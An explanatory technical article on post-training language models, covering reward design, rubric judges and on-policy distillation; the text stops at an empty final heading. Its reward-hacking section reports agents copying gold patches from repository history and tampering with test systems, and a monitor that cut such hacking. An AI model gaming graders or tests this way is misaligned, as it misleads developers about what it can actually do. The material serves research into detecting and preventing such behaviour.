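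The model has to write all of this text during training, one token at a time. NVIDIA runs generation and updates in parallel, and generation is usually slower because a few very long rollouts hold up the batch. Letting the model draft five tokens ahead and check them together made generation 1.46 times faster. Rollouts that use tools also need sandboxes in which to run their commands. Of the software failures in these runs, 56% came from the systems that generate text and 36% from sandboxes and tool calls.

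### Rewards for individual steps

*DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO with denser rewards. A process reward model, a network trained to evaluate partial solutions, gives a score at the end of each reasoning step. GRPO normalises these scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its step onwards.

If the three steps of a rollout have normalised scores of +1, +0.5 and −2, their tokens get advantages of −0.5, −1.5 and −2. The error in the final step gets the largest penalty, but the sound steps before it also become less likely because they led to the error. An outcome reward would have given all three steps the same penalty.

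Step scores need a grader that can judge unfinished work, and a learned grader can be wrong at every step. NVIDIA used a simpler dense signal for its software-engineering specialist. Hidden tests gave each trajectory a single reward, and the training code also assigned a negative advantage to the tokens in any malformed tool call or reasoning. A program can find such errors reliably, but it can't determine whether a well-formed command was a good idea.

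### Programs and tests as graders

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program grades the model's attempts by checking a final answer or running tests on code. This grading takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but a test covers only what its writer thought to check.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how to build such tests. The team's software takes a real change to an open-source project and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. It restores the project to its state before the fix, then confirms that the tests fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. This proves that the tests distinguish the two versions, but not that they match the instructions the model receives. Some instructions refer to private Slack discussions, and some tests pass only if the code reproduces the original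 programmer's typing errors.

When a test misgrades the model's work, training discourages correct solutions or reinforces faulty ones. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 2.3% of sampled rewarded rollouts in one NVIDIA dataset were wrong fixes. Bad tests can also make a task look hard. The Qwen Team found far more low-quality tasks among those its model never solved than among those it solved often. Filtering out poor tasks before RL improved results on two of three software benchmarks and left the third about the same.

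### Learned reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is used for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a poem is good. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. In the standard Bradley–Terry version, a score difference of 1 corresponds to about a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scored response.

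Uncertainty in the training data carries over to the reward model. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. A reward model can also become outdated as the policy writes responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. *DeepSeekMath* describes retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs, mixed with 10% of the older data.

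### Model judges and rubrics

Many developers now have a language model judge each response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that prompt. The reward is the weight of the good features present plus the weight of the bad features absent, divided by the total weight. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for naming a drug interaction, 3 for advising a visit to a doctor and a penalty of 2 for recommending an antibiotic. A response that names the interaction, omits the advice and avoids the antibiotic scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7.

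In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much the judge's quality matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria the judge had newly credited and counted how many a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

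| Judge during training | Medical: new credits rejected | Science: new credits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On the untrained model's medical answers, the weaker judge wrongly credited 10% of criteria and the stronger one 5%, a modest difference that became large during RL. The most common error was crediting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

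Using a stronger judge doesn't fix a poor rubric. Even after training with the stronger judge, graders using the rubric preferred the trained model, while graders asked for an overall opinion preferred the model from before training. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. Most of the criteria rewarded including specific content, so adding content was a good way to raise the score.

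DeepSeek (2026) reports training its DeepSeek-V4 models without scalar reward models on tasks that are hard to verify. It instead uses a generative reward model, which evaluates each response by reasoning about it with a rubric. The same network acts as both policy and judge, and RL trains it in both roles. DeepSeek says this makes the scores robust and requires few human annotations. It also means the judge improves along with the policy. The risk is that a gap in the network's knowledge may both cause an error in a response and keep the network from detecting it. Mahmoud and colleagues used judges from three model families in their evaluation, partly to avoid depending on any one.

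### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task the reward was supposed to measure. The formula for the optimal policy explains why it is so persistent. The exponential weight depends only on the reward, so a response that fools the grader has its probability multiplied by the same factor as one that does the task and gets the same score. If the grader is easier to fool than the task is to do, the model will also produce responses that fool it more often, and each success makes the next more likely.

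While training the chat specialist for Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA found that as its policies became more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller or weaker than the policy. Reward models that reason before giving a score helped, but many failures remained. NVIDIA then built a larger judge from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself. This judge compares two responses and can follow principles that the developers supply. The report gives no rates of reward hacking, so it's unclear how much the larger judge helped. Mahmoud and colleagues saw nearly the same rise in wrongly credited criteria with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which suggests that the judge's weaknesses can matter more than the policy's size.

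The software-engineering specialist, whose reward came from hidden tests, had a different problem. The agent could sometimes find the reference solution, known as the gold patch. Each task used a copy of a real project, and the project's version history could contain the later change that fixed the bug, which the agent could copy. NVIDIA rebuilt each repository to look like a fresh copy from the moment before the fix, deleting later changes so that no recovery command could bring them back. It also blocked commands that would fetch the history over the network or download files from GitHub. Better tests wouldn't have helped, because the copied patch does fix the bug and a check of the final code can't detect how the agent obtained it.

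The Qwen Team found the same behaviour after removing later changes from the project histories. In its training data, rollouts that retrieved solution files passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all rollouts. Rollouts that tampered with the test system passed only 41% of the time. RL would therefore tend to reinforce retrieving solution files more than tampering with the test system.

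The team therefore added a monitor that examines the agent's actions as well as its final code. The monitor and the filter for bad tasks together cut the share of benchmark problems solved by hacking from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The combined pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer looking only at test results would have chosen the model that hacked more.

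## On-policy distillation: a teacher grades the student's tokens

On-policy distillation (OPD) replaces RL's grader with a teacher, so it needs no reference answers, tests or reward model.

### From DAgger to Thinking Machines

The idea is older than large language models. DAgger, the 2011 algorithm by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, lets a learner act, records the situations it gets into and asks an expert what to do in each one. It then adds the answers to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats the cycle. If the learner steers a simulated car towards the edge of the track, the expert supplies a correction that might never appear in recordings of the expert's own driving. Thinking Machines describes DAgger as an iterative form of SFT because the learner imitates the one action the expert names for each situation.

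Two papers from 2023 adapted the idea to language models, using a teacher's probabilities in place of an expert's actions. *MiniLLM*, by Gu and colleagues, used the policy gradient from RL to train the student to minimise reverse KL over whole responses. Song and Zheng point out that this objective accounts for how each token changes the prefixes that follow. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* introduced generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), which compares the two models' next-token distributions one prefix at a time. GKD also lets researchers choose separately what fraction of the training responses the student writes and which divergence measures the gap between the distributions.

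The method spread in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen team used it for Qwen3 and, by Thinking Machines' account, got a better mathematics score than with RL at about a tenth of the cost. Thinking Machines then tried to replicate the result with a simpler recipe and published the code. The recipe uses the difference between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities as an RL advantage.

### One update, step by step

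The recipe has four steps:

1. The student writes a response, and the program stores the log-probability that the student gave to each token.
2. The teacher processes the prompt and the response, and returns its own log-probability for each of those tokens.
3. The program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's. The result is the token's advantage.
4. A policy-gradient update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

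With p for the student's probability and q for the teacher's, the advantage is

$$A_t = \log \frac{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The teacher's step is fast because it can process all the tokens of a finished response in a single pass, while the student has to generate them one by one. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, run each teacher as a separate service that receives a response as soon as the student finishes it. The teacher grades that response while the student generates others, so grading adds almost nothing to the running time.

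The table shows the advantage of each possible opening for the earlier sum, 5 + 2 × 3, and how an update changes the three logits, in multiples of the step size.

| Student writes | Student p | Teacher q | Advantage | Change to "5" | Change to "First" | Change to "2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5" | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 | −1.15 | +0.69 | +0.46 |
| "First" | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.15 | −0.08 | +0.11 | −0.03 |
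| "2" | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.10 | −0.55 | −0.33 | +0.88 |
| Average over draws | | | −0.89 | −0.71 | +0.31 | +0.40 |

When the student writes "5", the penalty raises "First" more than "2", as in the GRPO example, but over many draws "2" gains the most. The average advantage is the negative of the reverse KL from the earlier table, and the average changes in the last row are exactly those that reduce the reverse KL at this prefix.

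Later tokens get their own advantages. Once the student has written "5 + 2 = 7, 7 × 3 =", a competent teacher also gives "21" a high probability, so the wrong answer receives almost no penalty. Thinking Machines shows the same pattern in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student's real attempt at a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and overlooked that ice melts. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the misleading phrases, while the final answer, which followed predictably from them, went unpenalised.

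### Why RL code needs so little change

An RL system with a KL penalty already samples rollouts and compares the policy with a frozen reference model. Replacing the reference model with the teacher and removing the task reward turns this into OPD, which Thinking Machines describes as a one-line change. The formula for the best policy under the penalty gives the same result, because when every response earns the same reward, the best policy is the reference model, which is now the teacher.

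OPD also needs only one rollout per prompt, because it compares each token with the teacher. GRPO needs several to compute its baseline. For the OPD stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA used batches of 1,024 prompts with one rollout each, and found no benefit from more rollouts per prompt.

Other safeguards carry over from RL. NVIDIA corrects for slightly outdated rollouts with a clipped probability ratio, much as GRPO does. Ma and colleagues also clip the advantage itself at 5 in either direction. A token reaches this limit when one model gives it about 148 times the probability the other does.

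OPD can also train the student on unfinished responses. An outcome reward usually requires a final answer, but in standard OPD each advantage depends only on a token and its prefix, not on what comes later. The first 2,000 tokens of a long solution therefore provide 2,000 advantages, even if the student never finishes it.

### The exact gradient and the usual shortcut

The student's tokens determine which prefixes it reaches next. The reverse KL over a whole response is the sum of the reverse KLs at each prefix, averaged over the student's own responses. The student can lower it by moving closer to the teacher at the prefixes it already reaches, or by steering towards prefixes where the two models agree more. The exact gradient covers both. It weights each token by its own log-ratio plus all the later ones, whereas the per-token version keeps only the token's own. A discount factor γ between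 0 and 1 connects the two:

$$\text{weight of token } t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t} A_{t'}$$

Setting γ to 1 gives the exact gradient, and setting it to 0 gives the per-token version. Suppose the student opens with "First", which has an advantage of +0.15, and then writes two tokens with advantages of −2 and −1. With γ at 0, the weight on "First" is 0.15, so the update makes it more likely. With γ at 1, the weight is 0.15 − 2 − 1 = −2.85, so the update makes "First" less likely, because it led to text on which the models disagree. With γ at 0.5, the weight is −1.10.

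The per-token version is therefore a biased estimate of the whole-response gradient. Some papers blur this point. Ma and colleagues, for example, present the per-token formula as the gradient of their objective, although it is exact only for a fixed set of prefixes. If the student can match the teacher everywhere, both versions have the same optimum despite the bias. A small student that can't may reach a different solution with the per-token version, because only the exact gradient trains it to avoid prefixes from which it continues badly.

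In return, the per-token update is much less noisy. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two updates for a response of T tokens, assuming that log-ratios and single-token gradients have a fixed maximum size. The per-token update adds up T terms of limited size, so its variance can grow no faster than T². Each term in the exact update can contain up to T log-ratios, which raises the limit to T⁴. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens therefore multiplies the per-token limit by 100 and the exact one by 10,000.

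These are worst-case limits, and real training runs may be far below them. In a toy experiment by Fu and colleagues, though, a larger γ generally raised the variance, and with γ at 1 the policy drifted instead of moving steadily towards its target. Thinking Machines tried discount factors above zero on language models and saw no improvement. The evidence is limited but favours the shortcut, especially for rollouts as long as NVIDIA's, which can reach 192,000 tokens.

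### One token, the top k or the whole vocabulary

The recipe above compares the models only on the token that the student wrote. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call this sampled-token version the most common in earlier work. A developer who has the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary could instead apply the last row of the table directly at every prefix, which avoids the noise from sampling a single token. Top-k methods lie between the two and compare the models on a short list of likely tokens, often 16 or 64.

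For a batch of 1,000 responses of 10,000 tokens each, the sampled-token version needs 10 million numbers from the teacher, while the full comparison needs a trillion if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. To avoid storing them all when training DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek saves only the teacher's last hidden state at each position, a much smaller vector, and uses the teacher's final layer to recompute the logits from it when needed. It also sorts the training samples by teacher, so that each teacher's final layer loads only once per small batch.

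A top-k loss has to handle the tokens it leaves out, and the obvious formula does so badly. Suppose the list holds the teacher's two most likely openings, "2" at 0.60 and "First" at 0.35. Dropping "5" from the reverse KL sum leaves a loss that is lowest when the student gives each listed token only 1/e, or about 37%, of the teacher's probability. The student would put 0.22 on "2", 0.13 on "First" and the remaining 0.65 on "5", the opening it should abandon. Ma and colleagues correct this with two extra terms:

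$$\sum_{v \in \text{top-}k} \Big[\, p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} - p(v) + q(v) \Big]$$

Each bracket is zero when the two probabilities are equal and is positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher on the listed tokens.

Fu and colleagues and Li and colleagues instead rescale both models' probabilities so that they sum to one within the list. This compares the listed tokens with one another but ignores how much probability lies outside the list. In the example, the student could keep "5" at 0.50 without any penalty, as long as it split the other half between "2" and "First" in the teacher's proportions. Fu and colleagues list the teacher's most likely tokens, as in this example. Li and colleagues list the student's, which here would include "5" but miss "2". Longer lists reduce the problem because they leave out less probability. In experiments by Li and colleagues,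 the tokens on both models' lists held 97% to 99% of each model's probability.

Developers disagree about whether the extra information is worth having.

| Source | Student and teachers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | One student, more than ten specialist teachers | Chose full vocabulary, because sampled tokens give noisy gradients and often unstable training; no comparison figures |
| NVIDIA | One student, more than ten specialist teachers, many with their own SFT data | Top-k and full vocabulary no better, and worse on some agent tasks; preliminary, no figures |
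| Li and colleagues | 1.5-billion-parameter student; teacher made from it by RL | One sampled token about as good as the top 4, 16 or 64; top 1 clearly worse |
| Ma and colleagues | 30-billion-parameter student; teachers made from it by RL | Sampled token 0.937, top 64 0.909, where 0 is the starting student and 1 the teachers |
| Fu and colleagues | 7-billion-parameter student; teacher made from it by SFT | Mathematics average of 36.4 with sampled tokens and 41.7 with top-k |

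In theory, if the current student wrote the text, the sampled-token and full-vocabulary versions of reverse KL have the same average gradient and differ only in noise, so NVIDIA's result is surprising. NVIDIA suggests that matching the full distribution is too strong a constraint at prefixes the teacher would rarely produce, where its probabilities are less informative. But the sampled-token version uses the same probabilities at the same prefixes. The difference may instead come from the clipping and masking that the sampled-token version inherits from RL, which limit extreme updates. NVIDIA warns against concluding that the alternatives are fundamentally ineffective.

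Because the averages are equal, full-vocabulary reverse KL also does little to raise the probability of a good token that the student almost never writes. Song and Zheng note that penalising a sampled token doesn't identify a useful replacement. If the student's probability for "2" were 0.002 and "First" had the rest of its share, the logit of "2" would rise by an average of only 0.014 times the step size, whether the loss used the sampled token or the whole vocabulary. Forward KL would raise it by 0.598 times the step size. Some newer methods therefore add forward guidance. AOPD, for example, supplies the teacher's most likely tokens wherever the sampled token's advantage is zero or negative.

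A top-1 list does worse than a sampled token even though both use one token per position. Li and colleagues explain that sampling covers the likely tokens in proportion to their probability, so errors average out over training. A top-1 list always contains the student's most likely token, and a small change in the model can change which token that is.

How far apart the models start also matters. Ma and colleagues found little difference between the two forms when the teachers came from the student, with an initial reverse KL of about 0.04 nats per token. Replacing the mathematics teacher with a larger outside model raised the initial gap to about 0.19. The sampled-token score then fell to 0.600, and the top-k score fell to −1.190, far below the starting student's. But distance alone can't explain the disagreement, because Fu and colleagues also used a teacher that differed a good deal from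 the student, and top-k did better in their experiments.

The type of task doesn't explain the difference in results either. NVIDIA's problems arose on agent tasks such as Terminal Bench, which tests work in a computer terminal. But Fu and colleagues also used an agent task, ALFWorld, which involves chores in a simulated household, and switching from sampled tokens to top-k raised their success rate from 90.6% to 95.3%.

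Their mathematics results call for some caution. Two of the five benchmarks contain only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem in either changes the five-benchmark average by about 0.7 points. Masking troublesome special tokens, such as end-of-text markers, was also enough on its own to raise the sampled-token average from 36.4 to 40.7, closing most of the gap to top-k.

DeepSeek may prefer the full vocabulary because its training sequences can reach a million tokens. Fu and colleagues found that the gaps between teacher and student log-probabilities vary more at several later positions in a response, which would make single-token estimates noisier in long responses. DeepSeek hasn't published the comparison that would test this explanation. For shorter responses and a teacher trained from the student with RL, the measured results suggest that one sampled token is enough.

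Even the size of the advantage may matter little. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, replaced the advantage with +1 when the teacher gave the token a higher probability than the student did, and −1 when it gave a lower one. Across seven student–teacher pairs, this did about as well as the log-ratio. One 4-billion-parameter student averaged 65.1 on mathematics with the signs and 64.1 with the log-ratio. In another run, the same student scored 55.2 on code with the signs and 55.4 with the log-ratio.

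Lin and colleagues attribute this to repetition. The student keeps returning to similar prefixes, and once its probability passes the teacher's, the sign flips and pushes it back, much as a thermostat holds a temperature by only switching the heating on and off. In another run, they gave +1 only to tokens whose teacher probability was more than about 2.2 times the student's, and ignored the rest. Fewer than 1.5% of the tokens qualified, yet the student still averaged 64.5. This may help explain why a more detailed target often brings no gain.

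### When the models split text differently

Masking special tokens helps because OPD requires both models to split text in the same way. Fu and colleagues give the example of the marker that opens a model's reasoning. The student may write its opening bracket as a separate token, while the teacher's tokenizer joins the bracket to the letters that follow. The teacher then gives the bare bracket a low probability, so the loss penalizes the student for writing the same text the teacher would have written. Masking removes such tokens from the loss, but it can't help when the two vocabularies differ throughout.

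The easiest solution is to choose a teacher from the student's own model family. SFT on the teacher's text works with any tokenizer, but it trains the student on the teacher's prefixes instead of its own.

In *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) keep the student's prefixes by comparing the models on short chunks of text instead of single tokens. They retokenize the student's response with the teacher's tokenizer and end a chunk wherever the two token sequences have covered exactly the same text. Each model's log-probability for a chunk is the sum over its own tokens, and the difference between the two sums is the chunk's advantage.

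Suppose the student writes "unhappy" as two tokens, "un" and "happy", with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, while the teacher has a single token for the word and gives it a probability of 0.4. The student's probability for the chunk is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the advantage is ln(0.4/0.1), or +1.39. The method divides this between the student's tokens in proportion to their log-probabilities, so "un", which is less likely, gets +0.97 and "happy" gets +0.42. When both models use the same token, the formula reduces to ordinary OPD.

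Niu and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama student and a Qwen3 teacher of the same size. After SFT, the student averaged 35.1% on six benchmarks of mathematics, science and code, and OPD across the two tokenizers raised this to 40.7%. Two earlier ways of matching different vocabularies reached only 35.7% and 35.9%. The student's scores on the science benchmark were far below chance for a multiple-choice test, probably because it often answered in the wrong format, but excluding that benchmark barely changes the gain. With DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, the average rose from 48.8% to 52.0%.

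Chunk matching makes many more teachers usable, but it compares the models only on the text the student wrote, not on alternative tokens. A developer who wants top-k or full-vocabulary targets therefore still needs a shared vocabulary or a way to map one model's vocabulary onto the other's.

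## When on-policy distillation works and when it fails

A better teacher does not always produce a better student. Acikgoz and colleagues tested this on mathematics and science questions with three Qwen3 base models as students (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) and three larger Qwen3 models as teachers (8, 14 and 32 billion). The largest teacher never produced the best student. The 4-billion-parameter student averaged 32.7% with the smallest teacher, closing 65% of the gap to that teacher, and 29.3% with the largest, closing 43% of the gap. On-policy distillation still helped in these cases, but in others a strong teacher gives no benefit or makes the student worse.

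### Distilling forwards and backwards

Li and colleagues found that distilling from a strong teacher can have no effect. Their student was R1-Distill-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on text from its reasoning model R1. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, is the same model after further RL on mathematics. The other, R1-Distill-7B, is a larger model from the same DeepSeek series that scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B on competition problems. When trained with JustRL-1.5B, the student closed more than 80% of the gap to that teacher. With the same prompts and settings, it gained nothing from R1-Distill-7B.

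They then made JustRL-1.5B the student.

| Student | Teacher | Result of OPD |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B (the student after RL) | Closes over 80% of the gap |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | No improvement |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B (the student before RL) | Falls back almost exactly to its pre-RL score |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | Falls to about the same level |

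The third result occurs because OPD only trains the student to match its teacher, so distilling towards the pre-RL model undoes the RL. The fourth is more surprising, because R1-Distill-7B scores slightly higher than the student it made worse. The student also declined along nearly the same path with both teachers. Li and colleagues infer that the two teachers give almost the same probabilities on the text this student writes, and that the larger teacher scores higher because it fits the same training data better, not because it reasons differently.

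Acikgoz and colleagues saw a similar loss with other models. Their 4-billion-parameter student scored 38.5% after RL, 3.6 points below its 14-billion-parameter teacher, but OPD from that teacher then lowered the student's score to 28.4%. Running OPD after RL can therefore undo the gains from RL, even when the teacher scores higher than the student.

### Two proposed conditions

Li and colleagues propose that OPD works only if the student and teacher have compatible reasoning patterns and the teacher offers something the student has not already seen in training. They measure compatibility by overlap, the share of the student's 16 most likely next tokens that are also among the teacher's top 16, averaged over prefixes the student generated.

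One experiment tested the first condition by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two teachers that had broadly similar scores. One was the standard Qwen3-4B with its long reasoning mode switched off, and the other was the 4-billion-parameter base model after GRPO. The researchers expected the GRPO teacher to reason more like the student because both were close to their base models. It had the higher overlap with the student at the start and produced the better student. The overlaps later converged, but the difference in accuracy remained.

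The GRPO teacher's advantage in this comparison may come partly from the prompts, because the teacher had been trained on the same 17,000 mathematics problems that the student then used for OPD. In the group's later experiments, OPD worked better on prompts from the teacher's training, and using the teacher's usual instruction wording helped even when the problems stayed the same.

The evidence for the second condition is better controlled. R1-Distill-1.5B learned much more from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which is R1-Distill-7B after additional RL, than from R1-Distill-7B itself. The two teachers are the same size, so size alone can't explain why the original one failed. A pair of Qwen3 teachers, one with extra RL and one without, showed the same pattern. Acikgoz and colleagues also found that RL made their 14-billion-parameter teacher more useful. As RL improved the teacher, the student's gains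 grew too, and they levelled off when the teacher's did. The student ended up more accurate than the teacher had been before RL.

These experiments show that RL can give a teacher something that OPD passes on, but they are less conclusive about why. Li and colleagues have no measure of novelty apart from the result of distillation, so they can't distinguish a teacher with nothing new to offer from one whose knowledge the student can't use. All their experiments are also on mathematics.

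### Why some runs stall

In the successful runs, overlap rose steadily from about 72% to more than 91%, but with R1-Distill-7B it hardly changed. Li and colleagues then restricted the loss to tokens that appeared on both models' lists, and the student learned nearly as much as with the full loss. Training only on tokens that appeared on only one list worked much worse. OPD seems to work mainly by shifting probability among tokens that are already likely under both models.

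Although R1-Distill-7B failed as a teacher, it usually distinguished correct rollouts from incorrect ones. Given one of each, it gave the correct rollout a higher average advantage about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL-1.5B. Li and colleagues suggested that R1-Distill-7B's corrections at different tokens might pull the student's parameters in different directions and partly cancel, but they didn't test this.

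Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, did. If g is the parameter update that the teacher's correction at one prefix would cause, they define the coherence of the updates as

$$C = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}[\|g\|^2]}$$

Coherence is 1 if every prefix produces the same update and 0 if the updates cancel completely. For 7-billion-parameter students, coherence was about three times as high with an RL-trained teacher that worked as with a larger teacher that didn't. This supports the cancellation hypothesis.

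At 1.5 billion parameters, with the models for which Li and colleagues had made their proposal, coherence differed less. The successful teacher, JustRL-1.5B, disagreed more strongly with the student at the start, and by step 200 the student's sensitivity to the teacher's initial corrections had doubled. With R1-Distill-7B, that sensitivity had fallen to 0.83 times its starting value. Hong and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

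The RL-trained teachers and the larger teachers tended to disagree most with the student in different places. The RL-trained teachers' largest corrections were often at the start of sentences and at points that determine the next step, such as checking a result. The larger teachers' corrections fell more often on digits and recalled mathematical facts. A small model may be able to learn when to check its work within a few hundred updates, while better calculation and recall could require far more training. This would explain why the RL-trained teachers did better, though the experiments don't test it directly.

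### Does the teacher push towards correct answers?

A teacher's token probabilities can differ from a student's for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as favoring "therefore" over "so". In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues at Apple (2026) measured how often these differences help. At points where the student's rollouts branch, they sampled many continuations of each likely next token and counted how many reached a correct answer. From these counts they calculated the change to each token's logit that would most improve the student's success rate, which is also the average change from RL. They then compared it with the change from OPD using cosine similarity, where 1 means the two changes have the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite.

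In the earlier example of 5 + 2 × 3, the average RL pushes on "5", "First" and "2" were −0.10, 0 and +0.10, and the average OPD pushes were −0.71, +0.31 and +0.40. The cosine similarity between the two sets of pushes is 0.90, so the teacher is very helpful at this point.

Real teachers did much worse, averaging only about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. The students had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and were tested on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false reading questions. The teachers included larger models and copies of the student with a worked solution in the prompt. The standard deviation was 0.83 to 0.91, close to the maximum possible, so at most branching points the teacher pushed the student strongly in either the right or the wrong direction, and only slightly more often in the right one.

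The signal was better on rollouts that ended in a wrong answer. When Armandpour and colleagues gave more weight to choices that greatly affected success, the average was 0.09 to 0.12 on these rollouts and 0.01 to 0.05 on correct ones. The same pattern appeared on four competition mathematics problems with much longer solutions. Larger teachers were not consistently better, and the differences between teachers of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters were within the margin of error. The group suggests giving failed rollouts more weight in OPD, but it measured gradients and didn't train a student this way.

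### Longer answers, weaker grading

A student's errors and habits accumulate as it writes, so later prefixes can grow less like what the teacher would write. Li and colleagues trained R1-Distill-1.5B under six limits on response length, using JustRL-1.5B, a teacher that had already worked for this student. Limits of 500 and 1,000 tokens gave too little supervision, and 3,000 and 7,000 worked best. At 10,000 and 15,000, accuracy levelled off or declined, and late in training the overlap dropped sharply while the student's entropy jumped. In the 15,000-token run, high entropy first appeared at the end of responses and then spread towards the beginning.

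In another test, the teacher took over partway through a student's solution. Switching to the teacher after 1,000 tokens raised accuracy by 37 percentage points compared with letting the student continue, but switching after 16,000 tokens raised it by only 2 points.

This test is limited because it used only rollouts longer than 16,000 tokens, which probably come from harder problems or from attempts that had already gone wrong. It also measures whether the teacher can rescue a solution, while OPD needs the teacher to judge single tokens. A teacher might recognise a bad step in a solution that it can no longer rescue. Still, the training runs also became unstable in the late tokens, which suggests that the teacher's grades get worse too.

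Armandpour and colleagues found the opposite trend on BoolQ and on multiple-choice knowledge questions, where the teacher's signal became slightly more useful later in a response. But their BoolQ responses were only about 200 tokens long, and the early tokens were mostly formulaic. Both findings can be true if the signal improves once reasoning begins and gets worse thousands of tokens later.

Developers can limit the problem by shortening rollouts, since OPD doesn't require a final answer. For most agent tasks, NVIDIA has the student write a single turn instead of carrying out the whole task, mainly because tasks of very different lengths make training inefficient. A single turn also gives the student fewer chances to drift. It is unknown whether full-length rollouts would work better.

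### Collapse and the "unhackable" reward

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that look very much like reward hacking. Thinking Machines had called the reverse-KL reward "unhackable", in the sense that a low KL always means the teacher assigns a high probability to the student's behaviour. Cui, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B as the teacher, limited each rollout to about 8,000 tokens, and then tested both models on competition mathematics.

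| | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Reached the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before OPD | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after OPD | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Accuracy rose a little and the training loss fell smoothly, so a developer would not have noticed the problem from either number. The problem was already visible in the student's responses before training. When Cui and colleagues ranked these responses by average advantage, those near the top were longer and more repetitive, and almost none were correct. OPD then made such responses much more common, although the teacher hardly ever writes them. In a successful run with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the highest-ranked responses were shorter and more often correct.

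The teacher gives high probability to repetition because it scores each token given the text before it, and after several repetitions, another one is the most likely continuation. Fu and colleagues give an example in which a student falls into a loop and the teacher keeps assigning high probability to the repeated words.

Suppose a student writes 500 tokens of poor reasoning with an average advantage of −0.3, for a total of −150. If it then repeats itself for 7,500 tokens, the total stays near −150 but the average improves to about −0.02, because both models predict the repeated tokens almost perfectly and their advantages are therefore close to zero.

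The "unhackable" claim holds if training succeeds completely. If the reverse KL over whole responses were zero, the student would write exactly what the teacher writes, and this teacher doesn't write loops. But a student that starts far from the teacher can improve its average advantage in other ways long before it matches the teacher.

Hong and colleagues traced another failure step by step, using JustRL-1.5B to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had no training in long reasoning. At points where the student could either give its answer or keep working, its probability of answering fell from 0.74 to 0.19 after 20 updates and 0.07 after 100, well below the teacher's 0.30. After 20 updates, continuing led to a correct answer 29% of the time, about as often as answering at once, but after 100 updates it did so only 8% of the time. When the teacher continued from the same points, it was right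 60% of the time. The student had learned to choose longer reasoning as the teacher did, without learning to reason at length.

The student's accuracy on MATH fell substantially during these 100 updates, even though its loss also fell. On one fixed set of rollouts from the run, the loss fell from 0.79 to 0.06. The student was learning to match the teacher on incoherent text, where the teacher's predictions were uncertain.

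One remedy is to exclude bad rollouts, as Cui and colleagues did by setting the loss to zero on every response that reached the length limit. This eventually left only about a tenth of the responses in use, but raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 10.2% to 13.2%. With two larger teachers, the gains were 0.5 and 2.6 points. Starting from a student already trained with SFT on the teacher's responses prevented the collapse altogether and gave an average accuracy of 16.4%.

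### Warming up the student

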